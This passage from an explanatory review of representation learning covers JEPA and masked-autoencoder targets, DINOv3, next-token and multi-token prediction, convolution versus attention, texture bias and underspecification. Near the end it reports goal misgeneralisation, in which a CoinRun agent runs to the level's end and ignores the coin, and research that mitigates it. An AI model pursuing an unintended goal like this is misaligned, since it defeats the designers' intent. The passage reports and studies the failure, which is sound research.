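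| Method | Score of a useful direction | Score of an irrelevant direction | Condition for keeping the useful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreement | 1 | 1/(1 + α²) | α² > 0 |
| reconstruction | √S | √(N/(1 + α²)) | α² > N/S − 1 |

Neither agreement nor reconstruction is better for all data. Agreement depends only on the share of a direction's variance that survives the alteration, so any amount of noise in the irrelevant directions is enough. Reconstruction also depends on how large the variance is. If the irrelevant directions have four times the variance of the useful ones, α² must exceed 3 for reconstruction to work. If they have less variance than the useful ones, reconstruction works without any alterations, but agreement still needs some.

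Their experiments with deep networks fit the high-noise case. As they increased the corruption of ImageNet pictures from the mildest level to the most severe, the accuracy of a linear probe fell, relative to its initial value, by 25.1% for MAE, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. The three methods differ in more than their targets, though, and BYOL used a convolutional network while the others used transformers.

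In a more controlled comparison, Xie and Alanwar (2026, *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*) trained the same small encoder and predictor on 100 ImageNet classes to predict either pixels or the teacher's representations. They varied the shape of the hidden region but kept its area the same. The table shows linear-probe accuracy.

| Hidden region | Pixel target | Representation target |
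|---|---|---|
| horizontal strips, one patch tall | 52.9% | 40.3% |
| random patches | 55.1% | 40.8% |
| twelve small blocks | 59.2% | 49.1% |
| four blocks | 59.8% | 64.3% |
| two blocks | 59.1% | 65.3% |
| one block | 58.3% | 62.9% |

Predicting representations worked better than predicting pixels only when the mask hid large blocks. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to how easily simple interpolation can fill in a thin strip or a missing patch between visible neighbours. If the encoder learns only smooth, low-level features, its teacher soon produces targets of the same kind, which interpolation can predict. Pixel targets don't change during training, so they can't become easier to predict in this way. To test this explanation, Xie and Alanwar replaced the moving teacher with a frozen one that already had meaningful features, and the gap between random and block masks shrank from 19 percentage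 points to 1.5.

So the JEPA loss works partly because the hidden content can't be interpolated. But if the targets are too far from anything visible, the network can only guess. These results come from small networks, mostly with two runs per setting, and larger networks may work best with different masks.

### What happens at a large scale

The best-known large system of this type is Meta's *DINOv3*. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained this 6.7-billion-parameter model on a collection that included 1.7 billion web images. Its loss has three main parts. One makes the representations of different views of the same image agree, another trains the network to predict a teacher network's representations of masked patches, and a smaller third part spreads the features out.

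Researchers froze each network and trained a linear layer to label every region of a scene. The score was the area where the predicted and true regions overlapped, as a percentage of the total area they covered. DINOv3 scored 55.9, its predecessor DINOv2 scored 49.5, and SigLIP 2, which learns from images paired with text, scored 42.7. Size alone can't explain DINOv3's result, because Web-DINO, another 7-billion-parameter network trained with the DINO approach, also scored 42.7.

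Training for longer did not improve all the features. Classification accuracy kept rising, but the labelling of regions got worse after about 200,000 steps. The representations of individual patches had become more like the summary of the whole image, so they were less useful for locating things. Siméoni and colleagues repaired this with an extra loss term called Gram anchoring:

L_Gram = ‖X_S·X_Sᵀ − X_G·X_Gᵀ‖²

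X_S contains the network's patch features, one row per patch, and X_G contains those of an earlier version of the teacher. The products list the similarity of every pair of patches, so the term preserves which patches resemble each other while letting the features change. The term raised the region score from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the earlier teacher received the images at double resolution. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 88.2% to 88.0%, so a single accuracy figure can fail to reflect a substantial change in what a network represents. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) adds that the term's effect depends on network size and on which earlier features are used as the reference.

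The training data also mattered. With the same loss and 200,000 training steps, replacing raw web images with the selected mixture raised accuracy on a dataset of plant and animal species from 70.1% to 87.0%.

Pixels may nonetheless be a good target at scale. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) made three small changes to the masked autoencoder, trained it on two billion web images, and reported results comparable to or better than DINOv3's. The tendency that Balestriero and LeCun identified may still slow pixel training, but a good mask and enough data and capacity seem able to overcome much of it.

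### Predicting the next token

Language models mostly learn by predicting each token from the ones before it, with the loss

L = −(1/T) Σ_t ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

When a model predicts the next word after "The keys that the guard left on the table", it has to connect the verb to "keys", not to the nearer nouns "guard" and "table", to give "were" a higher probability than "was". This is easier if it represents "that the guard left on the table" as a unit attached to "keys". After "were", choosing between "missing" and "delicious" depends on what the sentence is about. A model can reduce its loss a good deal just by counting which words tend to follow each other, but representing grammar and meaning helps reduce it further, even though the text has no labels for either.

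Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, studied learning without labels using the Random Hierarchy Model, whose fixed rules rewrite symbols into longer and longer strings. The networks had to predict the last symbol of a string from the others. One experiment used three levels of rules and 32 symbols per level, and each symbol could become any of eight pairs.

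| Levels the model can use | Earlier tokens that help | Average number of possible last tokens | Upper bound on the loss | Training strings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32 | 3.47 | |
| 1 | 1 | 8.7 | 2.17 | about 340 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.1 | 1.13 | about 22,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.7 | 0.54 | about 1.4 million |

The number of strings increases so quickly because tokens farther apart have more random rule choices between them, which weakens their correlation. Memorising would take far more strings, since the grammar produces about 67 million. As with class labels, a network can learn from fewer strings by finding the synonyms, this time from their correlations with the last token.

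The test loss of transformers fell in steps that roughly matched these predictions. Cagnetta and Wyart also examined convolutional networks trained on a similar grammar and found that more data produced a deeper hierarchy of features. Each time the training set grew past a predicted size, representations in later layers stopped changing when synonyms were swapped at one more level of the grammar, but still changed when the hidden symbol itself did.

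With class labels, the lowest rules were the bottleneck. With next-token prediction, they are the easiest to learn, and the higher ones appear later.

The loss can determine whether a network is able to learn the hierarchy at all. When the rules use every possible combination of symbols, all strings are equally likely, so the earlier tokens don't help predict the last one. A network trained on next-token prediction then can't learn the rules, although one trained on class labels still can.

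Cagnetta and Wyart tested part of the theory on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, split into characters. In the Shakespeare text, correlations between characters weakened with distance t roughly as t^(−1.4), while the sampling noise shrinks as 1/√P with P training examples. The useful length of context should therefore grow as P^(1/2.8), so ten times the data makes about 2.3 times as much context useful. Models limited to shorter contexts stopped improving at the predicted training set sizes. The test supports the link between correlations and useful context, whether or not a tree produced the correlations.

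### Changing what the network predicts

For grammars with many levels, predicting tokens is an inefficient way to learn the upper ones, because the target always stays at the bottom of the tree. Korchinski and colleagues compared it with predicting the network's own representations. If v is the number of symbols per level, m the number of ways to write each, and L the number of levels, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two targets require

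- v·m^(L+1) examples for tokens
- v·m³ examples for the network's own representations

With 16 symbols, four ways to write each and four levels, predicting tokens takes about 16,000 examples, while predicting the teacher's output takes about 1,000. Once the network represents one level, the teacher's output contains that level's symbols, and predicting a neighbouring symbol there is no harder than it was at the bottom. The 2024 formula for tokens grows faster with depth than the formula from Korchinski and colleagues, which takes into account that a network can use the hidden symbols it has already worked out as context.

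They proved the lower figure for an algorithm that alternates between prediction and clustering. In experiments, data2vec followed the lower figure, while transformers of the same size trained to predict masked tokens followed the higher one. The reduction remained in a network built from separate modules, even when each module learned only from its own loss, so training one level at a time was enough in that network. Nobody has yet shown a reduction this large on real text, and Korchinski and colleagues propose a direct comparison as the next step.

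A smaller change is to keep tokens as the target but predict several at once. Multi-token prediction adds an output layer for each of the next k tokens and averages their losses:

L = −(1/T) Σ_t (1/k) Σ_{i=1…k} ln p_i(x_{t+i} | x_1, …, x_t)

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, compared next-token and multi-token prediction on a simple planning task. Two paths lead away from a starting point, and the model has to write out the one that reaches a given end point. Only the first step requires a choice. During ordinary next-token training, the model is given the correct path so far, so it can predict every later step by following the only available connection. Models trained this way found the right path 50% of the time, no better than guessing, however much data they had. Models trained to predict one additional token reached 100%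 with half a million examples.

At test time both kinds of model produced one token at a time, so the difference came from what they had learned. In small two-layer transformers, the extra target trained the first layer to attend to the end point. The second layer then looked up which point leads there, so the model worked backwards from the goal. The ordinary loss did not produce this pattern. Huang and colleagues proved that training leads to this backward method in a simplified model, and found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer.

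The advantage also appeared on logic puzzles in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition holds. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at once. On a number game that requires reaching a target by arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2 already use multi-token prediction losses, according to *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), which proposes a different extra target, the order in which upcoming tokens will appear. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) argues that better answers don't guarantee consistent internal representations, because a model can still learn shortcuts that break the rules of the environment it describes.

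## How does the structure of the network steer what it learns?

Changing a network's structure can change the features it learns, even if the loss stays the same. The structure determines which inputs each unit receives, which weights must be equal, and what form the output takes. Many functions fit the same training data, and a network's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of them rather than others.

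### Filters, pooling, shortcuts and attention

Each unit in the digit classifier's first layer has 784 weights and a bias. A unit with local connections might receive only a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, so it needs only 25 weights and a bias. It can respond to a short stroke but not to a relation between opposite corners of the image, so a later layer has to combine the strokes.

In a convolutional network, the units for one feature also share their weights. The patch fits into the picture in 576 positions, so detecting one kind of stroke everywhere takes 26 shared numbers instead of 14,976 separate ones. Every position contributes to the gradient for the shared filter, and a stroke learned in one corner also activates the filter in the other corners. When the picture shifts, the map of activations shifts with it, so the layer is equivariant to shifts.

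Because pooling keeps only one value per neighbourhood, small shifts in the input often leave the output unchanged. This favours features that record whether something is present over ones that record exactly where it is.

A fully connected network could in principle learn to ignore small shifts and deformations, but Petrini found that it became less invariant to deformations during training. In that case, a kernel method with fixed features can do better. Convolutional networks did learn the invariance.

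Residual connections, which *Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space* (2026) calls the core idea of the widely used ResNet-50, add a block's input to its output. If an error signal travels back through ten one-dimensional layers with weights of 0.1, a plain chain multiplies it by 0.1 at each layer, leaving a ten-billionth of it. A residual chain multiplies it by 1.1 at each layer, or about 2.6 in total, so early layers receive a usable signal from the start of training. However, as in language models, later layers don't have to build on what the middle layers added.

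The vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced, replaces convolution with attention. It cuts the picture into patches and updates the vector for patch i with a weighted sum over all the patches:

Σ_j a_ij·v_j, where a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i·k_l)

Here q, k and v are learned linear functions of the patch vectors (the formula leaves out a scaling factor). A convolutional filter has the same weights for every picture, and each weight depends only on relative position. Attention weights depend on what the patches contain, and a single attention layer can connect any two patches.

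*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes a result by Cordonnier and colleagues that a transformer can learn convolutional filters if it has enough attention heads. Nine heads are enough for a 3-by-3 filter, with each head always attending to one relative position. But the transformer's architecture doesn't favor this arrangement, so it has to learn from data the structure that is built into a convolutional network.

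### A proof that shared filters save data

A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one by setting some weights to zero and others equal to each other. Any difference in how much data the two need must therefore come from training. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) used a symmetry of gradient descent to prove that such a difference exists.

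A fully connected network that starts from independent Gaussian weights does exactly as well, on average, on a rotated dataset as on the original. Suppose every input x is multiplied by the same orthogonal matrix R. A first layer with weights W computes Wx on the original data. If it starts from WRᵀ instead, it computes WRᵀRx = Wx on the rotated data, so all the network's activations and error signals are the same. The gradient for the first-layer weights is the error signal times the input, so each update rotates in the same way and the two networks match throughout training. Gaussian starting weights are just as likely to be WRᵀ as W, so performance averaged over starting weights is the same on both datasets.

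A rotation mixes all the pixels together, so a fully connected network that learns equally well from rotated images gains nothing from receiving the pixels unmixed. In a warm-up example from Li and colleagues, each input has a single non-zero entry, either +1 or −1, and the label is that entry's sign. Rotations preserve only lengths and angles, so the network's prediction for a new input can depend only on its dot products with the training inputs. With 1,000 entries and fewer than 500 examples, more than half of new inputs have their non-zero entry where no training input had one. Their dot products with the training inputs are all zero whether the entry is +1 or −1, so the network gets half of these inputs wrong, for an overall error of at least 25%. A convolutional network that applies the same weight to every entry and adds up the results needs only one example.

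The main theorem uses 2d independent Gaussian inputs and the label

y = sign(x_1² + … + x_d² − x_{d+1}² − … − x_{2d}²)

Deciding which half of an input has the larger sum of squares is like asking whether a picture's red channel is stronger than its green one. A small convolutional network can apply a shared filter, square the results and add them up over each half. It then has only two output weights and a bias to learn, so the number of examples it needs depends on the desired accuracy but not on the input dimension d.

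The number of examples a fully connected network needs grows as d². Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after any rotation, so a network that learns this task must learn every rotated version of it equally well. In each rotated version, the label compares the input's strength along a different set of directions, and the network must infer the version from the labels. Rotations in d dimensions have d(d − 1)/2 free angles. Li and colleagues showed that the number of clearly different versions grows exponentially with the number of angles, while n yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 2ⁿ versions. With two channels of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 1,024 and there are 523,776 angles. The number of examples needed is proportional to the number of angles, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant.

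The lower bound holds for any depth and width, and for gradient descent with momentum or weight decay. It doesn't cover Adam, because Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so rotating the inputs changes the course of training. Shuffling the input coordinates doesn't change it, and this weaker symmetry still gives a gap between fully connected and convolutional networks. For example, suppose two pixels in a ring of d are white, and the label depends on whether they are neighbours or have one pixel between them. A fully connected network needs at least d/10 examples to get the error down to 25%. A convolutional network that fits its training data needs nine for a 99% chance of making no errors.

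The theorem somewhat favours the convolutional network, because its pooling regions match the two halves exactly, and the guarantee for gradient descent covers only that network's second layer. But Li and colleagues found the same ranking with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the task was to tell whether the first colour channel was stronger than the second. That label has little to do with what a photograph shows, so the size of the gap on ordinary vision tasks has to be measured experimentally.

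### A cat with elephant skin

Local filters make it easy to learn textures, which repeat over a surface, and a network can recognise many objects from texture alone. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks do this. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted these images into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1%, and three other convolutional networks between 17.2% and 42.9%.

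The network's structure didn't force it to prefer texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. When trained on these pictures, the same ResNet-50 architecture chose shape over texture 81% of the time.

They also tested versions of ResNet-50 in which each feature can depend only on a patch of 9 by 9 pixels. On ordinary ImageNet, the correct class was among such a network's five best guesses 70.0% of the time, but on the repainted pictures this fell to 10.0%. Local features therefore work well enough on ordinary ImageNet that a network has little need to learn whole shapes. The unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the repainted pictures, so it could use larger patterns when local features weren't enough.

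Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "textures" in the test also contained contours and small shapes, and covered the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. More basically, the cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict may not be the one it needs on normal pictures.

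Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid disrupted local shape too, and a smoothing filter removed texture but kept most edges. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
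| people | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| Swin (transformer) | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on pictures with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The basic ResNet-50 depended most on local shapes, such as parts of objects, and much less on texture. But it kept 83.2% of its accuracy when the parts were in the wrong places. The arrangement of parts therefore seems to matter less to this network than we would expect from the familiar account, in which parts combine into whole objects.

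Neither test isolates its cue perfectly. Smoothing leaves some texture, and shuffling creates artificial edges. Modern training often includes pictures with missing blocks, which may have prepared those networks for shuffled pictures.

### Separating the network from its training

Better training, with no change in architecture, more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the finer shuffling (second and third rows of the table). This brought it close to the plain vision transformer, so comparing an old convolutional network with a new transformer mixes the effects of architecture and training. Architecture or size may still matter, since EfficientNet stayed at 24.0% despite a modern training procedure. Burgert and colleagues summarize *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) as finding that the training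 objective and augmentations such as blurring mattered more than changes of architecture.

The training data also affect what a network learns. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in the same basic way on different kinds of images. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite images depended more on texture, which makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas.

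*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) used a regression to separate these influences on accuracy for distorted and unusual pictures. Larger training sets had the biggest effect, but transformers also had a separate advantage. One transformer trained on 14 million images had higher average accuracy than people across 17 test sets, but none of the networks matched the human preference for shape. According to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), Conwell and colleagues found that convolutional networks and transformers matched activity in human visual areas about equally well under the same training conditions, and that the objective and the training images had more influence.

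Vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model, choose shape more often than ResNet-50 did. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found that these models chose shape between 52.9% and 73.8% of the time on the conflicting images when answering multiple-choice questions. Much of this preference seems to come from the image network. CLIP's vision transformer scores about 60% without a language model, and most of the combined models that were compared with their own image networks differed from them by less than five percentage points. Changing the prompt also moved one model's score between 49% and 72%.

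It is less clear whether training with captions also increases shape preference in convolutional networks. The 2024 paper found the increase in transformers but not in convolutional networks, while *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports a significant shape preference in CLIP's convolutional versions as well. It also found that the preference weakened after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet but persisted when the fine-tuning kept CLIP's contrastive loss. So the loss can change this preference even when the network's architecture stays the same.

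Current models still differ widely in which features they prefer. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested seven other conflicts, such as an object shown with the written word for a different object. Models in the Qwen3.5 family chose the object anywhere from 29.4% to 96.5% of the time. Prompts could direct models to the word or the object almost perfectly, but worked poorly for directing them to fine or coarse detail. Adding a few trained vectors to the image network's input, with all its weights frozen, raised the preference for the chosen level of detail, or for the foreground or background, to between 87% and 99%, compared with at most 68% for prompts on the same models. A preference measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to which features a network can use.

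### Convolution against attention at scale

In the first large comparison of attention with convolution, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* reported that vision transformers needed a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same accuracy after transfer. Adding convolutional layers to the transformer helped slightly when training used little computation, and not at all in larger models. However, *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) notes in its review of the experiments that ResNets did better with less pre-training data. This led to the common view that the assumptions built into convolution help when data are scarce but not when they are plentiful.

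Those ResNets were an old design. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernised the convolutional network and matched or slightly beat Swin transformers of similar size, including after pre-training on a larger dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues then pre-trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images.

| Network | Estimated pre-training time (TPU-v4 core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
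|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The transformer results come from earlier papers that used a three-billion-image version of the dataset, and the convolutional networks were better suited to this chip. Even so, the table shows no sign that convolutional networks perform worse than transformers at this scale.

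Convolutional networks and transformers differ more clearly on medical scans. Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, trained one of each on the same 2.1 million three-dimensional scans, using masked autoencoding for both. The convolutional network was better at outlining organs and tumours and at detecting small structures, while the transformer was better at classifying whole scans, finding similar ones and producing features for written reports. The difference remained even after pre-training on this many scans, as one would expect if local filters favour precise positions and attention favours information about the whole scan.

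The result also depends on the task and the surrounding system. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compared two versions of one object detector on satellite images. The version with a 95-million-parameter convolutional network scored 11 points higher than the one with a 97-million-parameter transformer, but the gap narrowed on a larger dataset. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) tested different image networks inside a vision-language model, all pre-trained on ImageNet at the same resolution. VMamba performed best overall. It is a state-space model rather than a convolutional network or transformer, and it scans the patches in order while updating a running memory.

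### Does structure matter less as data grow?

This question is hard to test on photographs because their symmetries are only approximate. A dog is still a dog if it moves to another part of the frame, but the sky is usually at the top. Some symmetries in physics are exact. If we rotate a molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network can have this equivariance built in, or it can learn it from randomly rotated examples.

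*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one at predicting how solid objects move and collide. The equivariant transformer needed less data, but training the ordinary one on rotated examples closed most of that gap after enough passes through the data. When both used the same amount of computation, the equivariant transformer did better by a similar factor across a thousandfold range of amounts. This comparison counts only arithmetic operations, and the equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently, so its advantage in training time may be smaller.

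Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grows. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecules to predict energies and forces, and in each case the loss fell roughly as C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation.

| Network | Treatment of rotations | γ | Loss remaining after ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
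| MPNN | none built in | 0.14 | 72% |
| EGNN | equivariant vectors | 0.17 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles that rotations don't change | 0.26 | 56% |
| eSEN | equivariant higher-order tensors | 0.40 | 40% |

Training the first network on five extra rotated copies of each molecule took six times as much computation and left γ unchanged. The four networks differ in more than symmetry, for example in how many atoms contribute to each step, so the table alone can't show that symmetry causes the whole improvement. But γ also rose within eSEN when only the order of its tensors increased, and the ranking held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations. All the models fitted on a single graphics processor, so the trend might not continue in much larger models.

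Plenty of data and good training can largely make up for missing assumptions when networks learn from photographs, but they haven't done so for exact physical symmetries in these experiments. A plausible reason is that building in an exact symmetry never rules out the right answer, while building in an approximate one can start to hinder the network once there are enough data to learn the exceptions.

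### Several heads on shared layers

The output head, the last layer or few layers, also influences the features below it. Training with a head that averages over all positions does little to make the shared layers preserve location, while a head that labels every pixel depends on that information. Hui and colleagues showed in experiments with merged classes that training a head to separate two broad groups also encourages fewer distinctions in the features than training one to separate eight classes.

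A network can have several heads, so that one set of features serves several tasks. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's networks predict one energy for the whole molecule and a force with three components for each of its n atoms, using the loss

L = (λ_e/n)·|energy error| + (λ_f/n)·Σ |force error on atom i|

For a molecule with 20 atoms, the force head adds 60 target numbers to the single energy, giving the shared layers much more to learn from. The two tasks are closely related because forces are determined by how the energy changes when atoms move. After this training, one can remove the force head and calculate the forces from the energy instead.

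Tasks interfere when they require conflicting changes to the shared weights. The gradient for these weights is the weighted sum of the gradients from all the heads. Suppose there are two shared weights, and the gradients are (1, 0) for the first task and (−2, 1) for the second. With equal weighting, the sum is (−1, 1), and a small step in the opposite direction lowers the second loss but raises the first. If the second task's gradient is weighted between 0.4 and 0.5 times as heavily as the first's, both losses fall. Outside that range, one task improves at the other's expense. The right balance can change as the gradients change during training.

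Interference can also occur with a single head. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ordinary and repainted pictures together, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was 74.6%, compared with 76.1% for the original network trained only on ordinary pictures. Further training on ordinary pictures alone raised it to 76.7%. After this extra training, the combined features were also better for locating objects, scoring 75.1 compared with the original network's 70.7.

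Tasks can conflict even when they are trained at different times. Harsy and colleagues reused their pre-trained networks for one task after another, with a suitable head for each. Learning to fill in missing parts of scans made the transformer much better at classification, but left the convolutional network worse at it than an identical one trained from scratch. They suggest that reconstruction gave the convolutional network features that were too local for classifying whole scans, even though those features helped it to outline organs.

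## Can networks with the same loss learn different features?

The loss, the data and the architecture don't fully determine which features a network learns. Even the two-weight network can reach zero loss with opposite hidden activations, and larger networks have far more ways to reach the same loss with different activations. These differences matter when someone uses the features for something the loss never measured, such as a new task or an unusual input.

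### One function, many hidden representations

Suppose a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs must copy its input. One solution leaves both inputs unchanged in each layer. Another multiplies the first input by 10 in the first layer and divides it by 10 in the second. Both networks have zero loss on every possible input, so measuring loss on a test set cannot distinguish them.

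Their hidden representations differ, though. In the first network's hidden layer, the input (0, 0) is at a distance of 1 from (1, 0) and 2 from (0, 2). In the second network's hidden layer, those distances are 10 and 2, so (0, 0) is closer to (0, 2) instead.

The same trick works with any invertible matrix Q. If W1 and W2 are the two layers' weights, replacing them with QW1 and W2Q⁻¹ changes the hidden layer but not the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every solution of a two-layer linear network trained with squared error. In one example, the network had to place items in a hierarchy of categories. Braun, Grant and Saxe found weights that solved this task perfectly, even though the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant and the distances between them were unrelated to the hierarchy.

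An extra condition, such as minimising the sum of all squared weights, can single out one set of distances. That sum is 4, the lowest possible, in the first copying network and about 102 in the second. All solutions that reach the minimum are the same up to rotations and reflections of the hidden layer, which change the activations of individual units but preserve distances. Minimising the squared hidden activations plus the squared output weights also gives unique distances, but usually different ones. In the hierarchy example, this second condition gave distances that followed the hierarchy, while the first gave distances that reflected both the hierarchy and the similarities between the raw inputs.

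Braun and colleagues then asked which practical advantages would favour such solutions. Robustness to noise in the weights does, but low error on new data and robustness to noisy inputs don't, because they depend only on the function that the whole network computes. Noise in the first layer's weights reaches the output multiplied by the second layer's weights, and noise in the second layer's weights is multiplied by the hidden activations, so the second layer's weights and the hidden activations both have to be small. If every weight in the copying networks receives independent noise of small variance σ², the expected squared error for the input (1, 0) is about 4σ² in the first network and 201σ² in the second.

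Weight decay imposes a condition of this kind during training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, tested its effect on linear networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs. Without weight decay, training in small steps preserves the imbalance between layers set by the starting weights, as in the two-weight network. Shi and colleagues compared 48 pairs of such runs at each training set size, and no pair agreed closely on either distances or nearest neighbours. With weight decay or small starting weights, pairs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples.

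Non-linear networks can also give the same answers with different hidden features. Braun and colleagues took a trained digit classifier with 1,024 ReLUs and rearranged its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer for any training digit. But they needed a special optimisation procedure, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training finds such weights. Shi and colleagues predicted that image classifiers trained without weight decay would disagree about nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer, but with 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed. Ordinary training seems to produce much less variation in features than the linear theory allows.

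### Equally accurate, until the inputs change

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for differences that ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies had almost identical accuracy on normal test pictures, but their accuracy on pixelated pictures varied more than ten times as much. Networks that detect a diabetic eye disease also performed about equally well on images from familiar types of camera, but much less consistently on images from a type that wasn't in the training data.

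D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for cases where the training set-up doesn't determine which of many equally accurate networks it will produce. Their evidence concerns the networks' outputs. Two networks that give different outputs for the same input must differ in what they compute, but they could differ only in a few features or in how the last layer weights them.

Shortcut learning is a related problem in which the network relies on a cue that works for the training data but fails elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. When the shapes appeared in new positions, the network classified them by position.

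In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a car or truck in the other. The digit always matched the vehicle, so either could be used to classify the picture. Replacing the digit with a random one reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while replacing the vehicle made almost no difference, so the networks had ignored the vehicle. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found that networks can even rely more on an easily extracted cue than on a more reliable one.

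Some learned features vary with the random seed, but a shortcut can be the same in every run. When several features fit the training data, simplicity bias leads training to choose the same one consistently, though not the one the designer wanted. Comparing networks trained with different seeds may therefore not reveal the shortcut.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of labels. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles.

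During training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward, so nothing in the objective favoured the first. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, an agent's skills carry over to new situations but it pursues an unintended goal. We can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the agent lacked a feature for coins or had one and didn't use it.

Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much less common when they placed the coin randomly in just a few per cent of the training levels. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reported a method that gets the agent to pursue the coin without new reward information from the changed levels.

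Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, changed the training objective from maximising average reward to minimising the worst regret in any level. An agent's regret in a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward it gets. If the coin is somewhere else in one level out of 1,000, ignoring it lowers the agent's average reward by only about 0.1%, so training may never correct this behaviour. But the agent's regret in that level is the whole reward, so it can't minimise its worst regret while ignoring the coin. They proved that minimising the worst regret rules out goal misgeneralisation in their formal setting, while approximately maximising average reward does not. In small grid worlds, regret-based training was more robust than ordinary training, although it didn't always find the ideal policy.

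### The same picture from two different networks

Differences between networks are hard to see in a classifier with thousands of units. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel draws one picture. Plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel gives a picture of that unit too.

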